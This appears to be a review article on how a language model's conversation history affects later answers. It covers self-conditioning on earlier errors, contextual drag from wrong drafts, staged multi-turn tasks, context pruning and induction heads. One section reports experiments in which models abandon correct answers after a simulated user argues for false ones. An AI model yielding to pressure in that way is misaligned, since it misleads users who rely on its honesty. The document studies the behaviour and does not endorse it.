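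The models' written thinking did not refer to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. A model that ignores the earlier totals has to add up all the words again. The paper does not explain how this fits its scoring rule, under which the true total would count as wrong if the previous total was wrong.

Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse as the error rate in the history rose, even when the researchers generated flawed reasoning to match the wrong answers. The history had to include reasoning because the models copied its format. When it contained only answers, they soon stopped reasoning, even though the prompt told them to reason. The Qwen3 thinking models therefore differed from the Gemma models both in their training and in what they could see of the earlier turns, and the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

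Removing old turns helped Gemma 3 12B keep going for longer. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, but it would fail in a conversation where an early instruction still applies. Telling Gemma models to recheck their previous total helped until the extra text filled the context. The same instruction made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

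Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of tasks that AI agents had failed. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They acknowledge that these figures depend on their own judgement. An agent that cannot do a task will also tend to repeat itself, even if its earlier mistakes are not affecting it.

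### One wrong number in a long ledger

A later experiment shows that one mistake can persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, copy two pieces of text and add two numbers. If a record's code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. In 20 runs, or 8,000 records, the model never got the count wrong.

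Serval then changed one of the model's replies, around the hundredth record, so that the count was 10 too high. The model continued from the false number in all 20 runs, and the count was still 10 too high 20 records later. If the count in the history was 111 instead of 101, the model's next reply was 112.

All those later replies would be correct under the scoring rule for the running sum, because each adds 1 to the previous count. This is a repeated error rather than self-conditioning, which would require the model to start adding incorrectly. The task also required continuing from the last count, and the only alternative was to recount more than a hundred messages.

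After the count went wrong, Serval put the right number in front of each later message, and all 20 runs returned to the true count within two records. In another test, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs when irrelevant text came before every message. It failed in none when a reminder of the right number followed that text, but in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. With only a single reminder after the first error, the count recovered for at least five records in 8 of 15 runs, and it later failed again in 4 of those. The reminders came from a program that knew the right count, and an ordinary chatbot would not have such a program.

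The duplicates are more relevant to self-conditioning. The model made more mistakes spotting them after the 200th record, so Serval recounted, stopping each run at its first mistake of any kind so that every decision counted followed an error-free history. The error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 records to 5 in 385 on one computer and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on another. Ten late errors are not many, and the later records included harder duplicates, some of which repeated a code from 300 records earlier. But the result shows that accuracy can decline during a conversation without any earlier mistakes, so a decline alone is not evidence of self-conditioning.

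### A wrong solution to the same problem

In the running sum and the ledger, the earlier mistakes were answers to earlier questions. But when people ask a model to try the same problem again, its failed attempt is still in the conversation. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models this way on eight tasks in maths, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. They use "contextual drag" to mean that a failed solution pulls the model towards new solutions with a similar structure.

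A model first solved each problem with no draft in view, which gave its clean-slate score. It then received the same problem with one or two wrong draft solutions. The prompt told it to check each draft step by step, state whether it was correct and write a correct solution. The drafts were complete written solutions without the thinking behind them. Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the maths tasks, and some lost much more. The table gives accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and on the Game of 24, a number puzzle that the researchers gave only to the open models:

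| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | AIME, two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | n/a | n/a |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 78.5% | 43.4% |
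| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 78.3% | 41.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost two thirds of its accuracy on the AIME math competition after one wrong draft, while Gemini 3 Pro lost none. Wrong drafts can still hurt the strongest models, since Gemini lost about 4 points on the 2025 competition and GPT-5 lost about 6 on a harder tournament.

The AIME figures come from only 10 of the competition's 30 problems, each attempted 16 times. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that good open models solved only some of the time. GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.7% on all 30 problems without drafts, so the chosen ones were harder for it than average, and a wrong draft would probably reduce accuracy less on easier problems. Losses were also large across 653 Game of 24 puzzles, so the effect is not due to the small number of AIME problems.

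Part of GPT-OSS-20B's loss came from the prompt. When the researchers kept the wrong draft but removed the instruction to check it, the model scored 41.3%. That accounts for about 24 of the 34 lost points. Qwen3-32B, however, scored higher with the instruction on difficult science questions, at 34.2% compared with 22.7% without it.

Correct drafts raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the same AIME problems to 73.1%. The formula for estimating copying gives s = 0.731 − 0.175 = 0.56, so the result depended on the draft in roughly 56% of attempts. The estimated accuracy in the remaining attempts is 0.175 / 0.444 = 39%, below the clean-slate score of 51.9%. This again suggests that something other than the draft's answer, such as the instructions or the longer input, made the task harder.

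These drafts usually came from other models. They were written by the three open models that did best on each task, which never included GPT-OSS-20B, and were shown as text to check, not as earlier assistant turns. This could matter because Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B stopped favouring a visible answer once the prompt attributed it to another model. Cheng and colleagues also ran one test in which GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own latest attempt. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while taking the most common answer from independent attempts improved accuracy.

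*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on conversations with uncorrected wrong answers, either in the user's question or in earlier assistant turns. These mistakes lowered performance by 38% on problems about shapes and 40% on coding problems. Increasing the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14%.

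Nam and colleagues' result need not contradict that of Vo and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o moved away from its earlier answers when it saw the same question thirty times. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the model gave the earlier answers itself, so they could vary. Nam and colleagues planted the same wrong answer each time, which also creates a label pattern for the model to continue.

### Measuring the pull with the Game of 24

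A model can get a second attempt wrong without following the first, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the first attempt made the second more similar to it. Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly with the Game of 24. The player gets four numbers and must make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, using each number exactly once.

Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into another, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is:

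- (1 × 2 + 3) × 4 = 20

Two correct solutions are:

- (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 = 24. Changing the first × to + is enough, so the distance from the draft is 1.
- (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 24. Removing the 2 and the first × leaves (1 + 3) × 4, and adding a + and a 2 beside the 4 completes the solution, so the distance is 4.

After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions that were closer to it, on average, than the ones they wrote for the same puzzle without seeing the draft. This might have been because the original prompt allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the difference remained when the researchers deleted that permission.

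Staying close to a failed draft can be sensible, as in the first solution in the example, which repairs the draft with one change. The distances show that drafts influence the structure of new solutions, and the accuracy figures show that this influence is harmful on average. Neither measures how many individual errors came from following the draft.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

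If models fail only because they trust the draft, a warning should solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues tested this by stating several times in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. Separately, they went back to the original runs and selected the attempts in which the model had itself judged the draft incorrect. The table gives accuracy on the ten AIME problems:

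| Model | No draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model judged the draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 76.9% | 93.3% |

The label made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with it (25.0%) than without it (43.8%). Qwen3-32B and Nemotron-32B recovered part of their losses. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test, five of the six models tested scored higher with a labelled draft than with no draft. The label is useful there because it rules out one of the options.

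The last column favours the models, since a model that correctly rejects a draft is more likely to be doing well on that problem already. Nemotron-32B even scored higher than it did with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored far below its no-draft level. Noticing that a solution is wrong and solving the problem without its influence therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

### Partial fixes and their cost

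Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft and then solves the problem with the rewritten version in view. In the second, it writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, keeps only the steps of the draft that look correct and fit the strategy, and solves the problem. Both methods at least double the computation.

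The better method depended on the task. On problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.6% with no draft and 42.3% with a wrong draft and no instruction to check it. Rewriting the draft raised the wrong-draft score to 62.2%, while filtering raised it to 45.8%. On the science questions, the model scored 47.0% with no draft and 26.7% with a wrong one. Filtering raised the wrong-draft score to 43.7%, while rewriting raised it to 33.3%. Both methods rely on the model to judge what is wrong with the draft.

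The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh. They built 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. After a correct draft, the example reasoning confirms it and reuses the answer. After a wrong one, it finds the error and then solves the problem from the beginning without mentioning the draft again. The table gives accuracy before and after this training on selected problems from AIME and from HMMT, a harder tournament:

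| Problems | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose after wrong drafts on all four sets but fell by 22 to 28 points after correct ones. On AIME 2024, the accuracy gap between correct and wrong drafts shrank from 56 points to 10, so the draft had much less influence. If half the drafts were correct, average accuracy would hardly change on AIME 2024 (from 45.3% to 45.6%) and would fall by about 10 points on the other three sets. This training would therefore help only where most drafts are wrong.

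Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only a correct final answer, raised accuracy after wrong drafts by 2 to 5 points. Nam and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the conversations they used for reinforcement learning. Their small open models did 43% to 60% better after flawed conversation histories than models trained without the mistakes.

### Does thinking protect a model?

Sinha and colleagues report that thinking fixes self-conditioning, while Cheng and colleagues find large drops in accuracy in models that think at length. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference, because both groups tested Qwen3 with thinking on. Its accuracy held steady on Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, but on Cheng and colleagues' AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% after one wrong draft.

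The histories were very different, however. In the running sum, the history contained wrong answers to earlier questions, given as numbers with the reasoning removed. The model could ignore them and add up the dictionary values itself. In the contextual drag tests, the history contained a complete but wrong solution to the same question the model had to answer, and the prompt included an instruction to read every step up to the first serious error. The model could therefore follow the solution's method as well as copy its answer. The problems were also ones that good models sometimes get wrong, so starting again was less likely to succeed than redoing an addition.

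So the two results are compatible. Thinking lets a model work from the current question when the history contains nothing that looks like a solution to it. Thinking helps less when the model has to think about the wrong solution. The experiments don't show which difference matters most, since the type of question, the visible reasoning, the instructions and the difficulty all changed together. Nam and colleagues' results suggest that a bare wrong answer to the same question can be enough, but their models could think only briefly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was limited to 2,048 thinking tokens.

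Even an unrelated history affects how a model thinks. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models a problem either alone or as the second turn of a conversation, after a different problem. The table gives results on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, second turn | Thinking tokens, alone | Thinking tokens, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
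| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% | 88.7% | 12,927 | 3,334 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 83.8% | 12,364 | 4,722 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 78.5% | 3,638 | 1,353 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 73.2% | 11,121 | 4,669 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3% | 72.5% | 10,762 | 4,476 |

Every model's reasoning was far shorter in the second turn, by as much as 74%, but accuracy fell by only 1 to 8 points. On olympiad mathematics problems, the reasoning shortened less, and one model's reasoning was slightly longer.

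The model wrote less mainly because it did less checking after reaching an answer. When problems from an easier maths set came in the second turn, Qwen3-32B wrote about 5% less before its first candidate answer and 21% less after it. Rodionov and colleagues also cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue from there. It stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the context contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The reasoning up to the cut was the same in both conditions, so the irrelevant text made the model more likely to stop.

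This matters for contextual drag because a wrong draft also makes the input longer, and a model that checks less is less likely to catch a mistake it picked up from the draft. Cheng and colleagues compared wrong drafts with no draft, so some of the losses they measured may come from the longer input.

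## How much do a model's own replies cost it in a long conversation?

Researchers or other models wrote most of the wrong totals and drafts in those experiments. In ordinary use, the history contains the model's own replies, which can be right or wrong, and the user will want to refer back to some of them. Removing them can therefore help or hurt. In one experiment, removing them raised a small model's accuracy on short maths problems by 29 percentage points. In another, blanking them lowered scores on programming tasks by about 13 points.

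### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Much of the evidence comes from a test in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban and colleagues. The test splits a task that would normally fit in one message into pieces, or "shards", which a simulated user reveals one message at a time. In one school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with Jay's sister, that Jay makes 20 an hour, that the goal is 60 and, finally, that some melt.

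A model that answers just before the last message will probably say 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The last message adds the melting, which lowers the rate to 20 − 8 = 12 an hour, so the right answer is 60 / 12 = 5 hours. But the conversation already contains "3 hours" and the working behind it, and the model may adjust that solution when it should start again.

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and maths. Scores averaged 39% lower when a task was split across several messages than when it came in the original single message. When the same pieces came as a list in one message, models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

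Newer models' scores also drop, but by less. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with scores from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by .137 and Grok 4.5's by .164, compared with .193 for the older GPT-4o and .224 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Replies were limited to 1,000 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. In *SCB* (2026), a spoken version of the test, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% when it heard the pieces in stages, which was 5 points lower than when it heard them all at once but 6.6 points higher than on the original wording.

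Models do not always do worse when a task arrives in stages. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and both did about as well as when they had the whole text. A translated sentence normally stays correct when the next one arrives, unlike the answer "3 hours", which becomes wrong once the melting is mentioned.

### Early answers and low scores

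Laban and colleagues also looked at when a model first attempted a full answer on programming and maths tasks. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models nearly always attempted an answer straight away on the other four tasks, so early and late attempts couldn't be compared there.

These figures do not show that the early replies caused the harm, because the experiment did not control when models first answered. Some problems look complete after the first message or two, which makes an early answer more likely, and later details may change those problems the most. The averages also mix programming with maths, and models may answer early more often on whichever is harder for them. When a model delays its answer because information is missing, it may also have interpreted the problem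 better in that run. Any of these could produce the gap even if the early attempt were removed from the conversation.

Two other observations fit the idea that a model's old attempts interfere with its later ones. Correct programs from staged conversations averaged 850 characters, against 668 when the task came in one message, as if the models had been adding to an old draft. On four of the tasks, adding a final message that restated everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when a list of the pieces was the only message. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation lowered its score by about 14 points. That conversation also included the user's scattered messages and made the input longer, so isolating the effect of the model's replies requires an experiment that keeps the user's messages and changes only what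 the assistant said.

### Removing or blanking the replies

Şenol ran such an experiment on 48 of the staged maths problems, each with four to nine messages. The models answered every problem twice, once with their earlier replies in view and once with only the user's messages:

| Model | Solved with its replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
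| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

Across the three models, 34 attempts succeeded only without the replies and 5 succeeded only with them. The difference for Llama 4 Scout was not statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 48 problems, and the 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's loss runs from 6 to 35 points. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

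Experiments with staged questions about videos found a similar result. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that deleting earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Deleting text also moves the remaining messages closer together, which might itself affect accuracy. So in the five open models, the experimenters also hid the replies while leaving every other word at its original position. This also recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so spreading a task over several messages lowers accuracy even when the model can't see its earlier replies.

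The average effect was much smaller in the largest experiment. Li and colleagues took 2,973 completed staged conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final reply again. This raised the average score by .027, from .550 to .577. Giving the task in stages had lowered the five models' scores by about .186 on average, so replacing their replies recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

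That average combines large effects in opposite directions:

| Conversations | Change after neutralization |
|---|---|
| All | +.027 |
| Calls to software tools | +.223 |
| Database queries | +.036 (not significant) |
| Programming | −.133 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −.149 |

Neutralization helped all five models write calls to software tools but made four of the five worse at programming. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a half-finished program is worth keeping, while a tool call is short and easy to write from scratch once the user has supplied all the settings.

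On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, neutralization turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. Some of these results would have changed if the model had simply written its last reply again, so both counts include changes that the edit did not cause. The average gain is not inflated in this way, because lucky and unlucky changes should roughly cancel across unselected conversations.

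"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a real reply, so the gain might have come from a shorter input. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the word to match the original reply's word count. On 264 conversations, the short version gained .069 and the long one .068. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the content of the replies matters more than their length. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −.039 to +.035, which is wide compared with an average gain of .027. Repeating "Acknowledged" at such length is also unusual in a conversation and may have effects of its own.

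It is unclear why Şenol found that GPT-4o-mini's own replies lowered its score by 21 points when the larger experiment found such a small effect. The type of task can't fully explain the difference, because neutralization changed scores only slightly on maths as well. One possible reason is Şenol's rule that every reply must end with a number or a request for more information, which created an unusually clear label pattern that Mistral-7B tended to continue. The experiments also differed in that one deleted the replies and the other replaced each one with a polite acknowledgement.

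### Editing one reply at a time

Blanking the whole history cannot show which replies did the damage. Li and colleagues therefore chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse in stages than with a single message, and edited one reply at a time:

1. Keep everything before the chosen reply.
2. Replace that reply with "Acknowledged".
3. Send the user's remaining messages exactly as recorded, and have the model write new replies to them.
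4. Compare the final score with the original one.

In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one such edit improved the score. Among those with a simple right or wrong result, 48.4% had an edit that turned failure into success.

Those percentages look impressive, but they need a control. Li and colleagues picked conversations that had gone badly, and some of them had gone badly by chance. Running them again without any edit would rescue a few. The experiment also tried about six edits per conversation and counted it if any of them helped. If a plain rerun succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent reruns is:

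- 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 10% and n = 6, this is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%. So if a rerun fixed one failure in ten, nearly half the conversations would appear to contain a harmful reply even though the edits did nothing. With r = 15%, the figure would be 62%.

This problem remains even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to zero. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o's good and bad runs of the same staged task differed by about 30 points at that setting. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential edits at zero temperature, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

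The necessary control covered 40 of the conversations, all with Qwen3-14B. For each of 219 edits, the model also continued from the same point with the original reply left in place. The edited version did better in 57 cases, worse in 35, and the same in 127. The gain was .085 after averaging within each conversation. Single replies therefore cause some failures, but the 63.7% is a poor measure of how many.

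On the same 40 conversations, blanking all the replies raised the score by .358 compared with regenerating only the last reply, over ten times the average gain across all conversations. The gain was larger because these 40 had already gone wrong, and blanking the replies removed unlucky guesses that regenerating the last one left in place. In conversations that are going well, blanking the replies removes good work, and this harm cancels most of the benefit across the whole collection.

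A reply's position is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Edits near the start helped slightly more often than later ones, but the correlation was weak (−.139), and distance to the last message made almost no difference (−.005). Most edits changed nothing, and about a tenth made the result worse.

### Keeping track of a changing situation

A staged maths problem ends after a few messages, but Şenol also built 100-turn conversations in which the model has to track something that changes, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. One message might report that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many the warehouse now holds. A program works out the right answer at every turn.

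GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B all started at about 60% accuracy and fell to about 10% after 20 turns. Accuracy from turn 21 onwards was 10% to 14% even in conversations where the questions stayed easy, so harder questions were not the reason for the drop. When the models instead received only the latest message and a correct summary of the current situation, accuracy was 82% to 86%.

The wrong answers were also surprisingly consistent. Şenol had GPT-4o-mini answer each question three times from the same history and compared the first five turns with the last twenty:

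| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .61 | .08 |
| Agreement between the three answers | .79 | .64 |
| Similarity of their wording | .94 | .98 |

If an earlier reply gives the stock as 50 crates when it is really 40, all three attempts may start from 50 and reach the same wrong total. Asking a model the same question several times, a common way to check whether it is guessing, would have given little warning here. None of the other measures Şenol tried gave reliable early warning across models either.

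This experiment does not show how much of the collapse came from the model's replies. The summary removed them, but it also replaced a long list of events in the user's messages with the correct current state, which would help any model. The missing comparison is a run with all the user's messages and none of the replies. Its result is hard to predict, because without earlier totals the model would have to calculate the stock from dozens of deliveries and transfers every time.

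Length alone doesn't necessarily cause such a collapse. The largest models avoided one in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, though adding a word's value to a total is far simpler than tracking several warehouses. Şenol's models were also weaker than current ones. Şenol excluded the newer Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest questions were too easy for it when asked one at a time.

### Asking again in a fresh context

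A related question is whether a model can recover an answer it has given up. *Knowledge After Collapse*, by Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, used questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then argued for a false answer in up to four messages, which moved from contradiction to an appeal to authority. Once the model accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation. They then asked the question again, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The table shows how often some of the models gave the right answer:

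| Model | Answers given up | Right in the same conversation | Right in a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93 | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 300 | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 87 | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 199 | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62 | 100% | 87.1% |

The two Llama models could still produce the right answer but rarely did so while the argument was in the conversation. For Qwen 3.5 4B and the DeepSeek model, asking again in the same conversation was nearly always enough to get the right answer. The wording of the final question differed between the two conditions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the history. In the 46-question comparison described earlier, which kept the wording identical, Llama 3.2 3B still lost more than half its right answers when given the full conversation, but the other two models showed no significant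 difference.

Larger models did no better in a new conversation. Six of them, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B, gave up a total of 87 answers. When asked those questions again, they got 79 right in the same conversation and 75 in a new one.

A model that fails to return to the right answer may hedge or decline to answer rather than repeat the false one. Of 126 replies that five of the smaller models gave with the full argument in view, 68 were right, 36 hedged or declined to answer, 20 endorsed the false answer, and two gave something else.

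When an argument has a lasting effect on a model's answers, telling the model to forget it may not be enough. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined five combinations of model and question set in which the effect was especially strong. It measured how much answers still differed from those in a clean conversation after an instruction to start afresh. The gap was .462 with the whole argument in view, .408 with the most forceful message removed, and .278 with the two most forceful removed. It came close to zero only when every message containing pressure was removed. These results concern the user's arguments as much as the model's replies, so they don't show how much harm the replies alone do.

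Starting a new conversation can also remove evidence the model needs to answer correctly. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj tested an automatic rule for Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Whenever a model changed its answer, the rule reran the question twice in new conversations and kept the result only if both answers agreed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of 200 questions where the user's correction was right, correct final answers fell from 163 to none, because the new conversations didn't include the evidence for the correction.

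### What happens in real chats

Staged tasks make a model's replies seem more dispensable than they are, because the user's messages contain everything needed for the solution. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) notes that removing the replies is ideal in such tasks "by construction". In real conversations, a draft, a decision or a search result may appear only in the assistant's replies.

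*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, by Huang and colleagues, tested this on 350 real conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models continued each conversation from the full history or from a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with 74.

Of the users' later messages, 36.4% needed no history. For example, one person asked for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film and then for an outline of an unmade Wes Anderson film. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete instructions, such as a request to use Python instead of Java. A model can often carry these out from the user's messages alone, by redoing the task from the beginning. The remaining 33.1% referred back without saying exactly what to change. When a user who has asked for references writes that the second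 one is not working, the model has to see the list it gave.

The results depended on how much of the history was left:

- **One-sentence summaries of each reply:** often as good as the full replies or better. New replies were about 25% shorter.
- **Only the latest exchange:** often as good as the full history.
- **The user's messages with a placeholder for each reply:** somewhat lower quality overall. The loss came from follow-ups, where GPT-5.2 won only about 30% of comparisons without the replies.
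- **No history:** much worse.

The replies in these histories came from the original chatbots, many of them versions of GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues had each model build up a history of its own replies instead, GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model gave better answers without those replies. GPT-5.2 and the small Qwen3-4B still did better with them. The quality of the replies may therefore matter, but the results don't simply track how strong the model is.

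A model can carry old material into a new answer, as GPT-5.2 did when a user switched plotting methods. The user first asked for code to plot data with UMAP, which draws data with many variables as a two-dimensional map, and later wrote "Use TSNE instead", naming another method for the same purpose. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code that measures distance in a way suited to yes-or-no data, but left it out when it could not see the earlier code. Huang and colleagues count this as a bug and say that the setting does not work with t-SNE. But the user may well have wanted to keep it, because it suits yes-or-no data with either method, and common t-SNE software lets programmers choose among many distance measures.

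In a clearer case, Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, though adults narrate both. The user then supplied an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract. The model included both novels in the abstract, but it did not when its earlier reply was left out of the context.

To estimate how common such cases are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 of GPT-5.2's replies. It flagged 104 of them (14.3%) as harmed by something in an earlier reply. The three most common types of error accounted for 96 of these. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated those 96, none was flagged again. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused the errors, not the length of the conversation.

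The conclusion is plausible, but the test was almost certain to support it. Claude was looking for errors carried over from earlier replies, after those replies had been replaced with passages from Wikipedia or random code. Like the one-at-a-time edits, the test also started from replies that had already gone wrong, but it lacked their control. Some of the errors would probably have disappeared even if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original history.

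It is unclear why summaries work so well. In one conversation, a user asked GPT-5.2 or another model to write code that followed a function outline the user had just supplied. The history contained a reply of about 36,000 characters with code for an earlier function, and the model reused that code and never wrote the new function. When a one-sentence summary replaced the reply, describing the earlier work without supplying text to copy, the model wrote the function the user wanted.

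Summaries do not help in the same way when the earlier reply was wrong. On staged tasks, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* found that a faithful summary of the history did not match the gain from rebuilding the task from the user's messages, even with more computation. This makes sense because an accurate summary of the snowball conversation would still include the wrong answer of 3 hours.

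A system that removed only the harmful replies would have to recognise them in advance, which is difficult. Huang and colleagues trained a program to predict when GPT-5.2 would do better with the full history, using the length and content of the conversation and the type of request. Its predictions were only weakly related to the judge's verdicts. Among the signals that were easy to interpret, the most useful was whether the user had asked for something new, but it was not statistically significant.

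## What happens inside the model when it copies?

Researchers can't easily tell from the outside which earlier replies will do harm, so some look inside the network for the parts that carry old text into new answers. They mostly study attention, because it is the only step in these networks that moves information between token positions.

A language model has a long list of numbers for each token in its input and updates the lists layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. At each token, a head works as follows:

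1. It computes a query from the current token's numbers, and a key from the numbers of every token so far.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It computes a value from each token's numbers and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's numbers.

If α_p is the weight on position p and v_p is the value from that position, then:

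- output = Σ α_p v_p

Researchers can switch a head off by setting its output to zero and then check what the model does without it.

### Induction heads

The best-known copying mechanism completes patterns of the form "A B … A" with "B". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate its effects with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears several times. Two heads in different layers work together:

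1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer adds the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. At the next "Mrs", the query of a head in a later layer matches the key at "Dursley", because that position now contains the information about "Mrs".
3. The later head, called the induction head, copies "Dursley" forward and makes it more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens A and B, even random ones, but it also causes mistakes. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and then mentions "Mrs Potter" for the first time, the rule predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs". Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there during the stage of training when induction heads form.

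Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This benefit grew abruptly early in training, as induction heads formed. One-layer models cannot form induction heads and showed little of the benefit. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer could do both steps an induction head requires, one-layer models improved too.

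The most direct evidence comes from switching off the induction heads. In small models made only of attention layers, this removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to somewhat larger models, which had to predict artificial sequences of tokens. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

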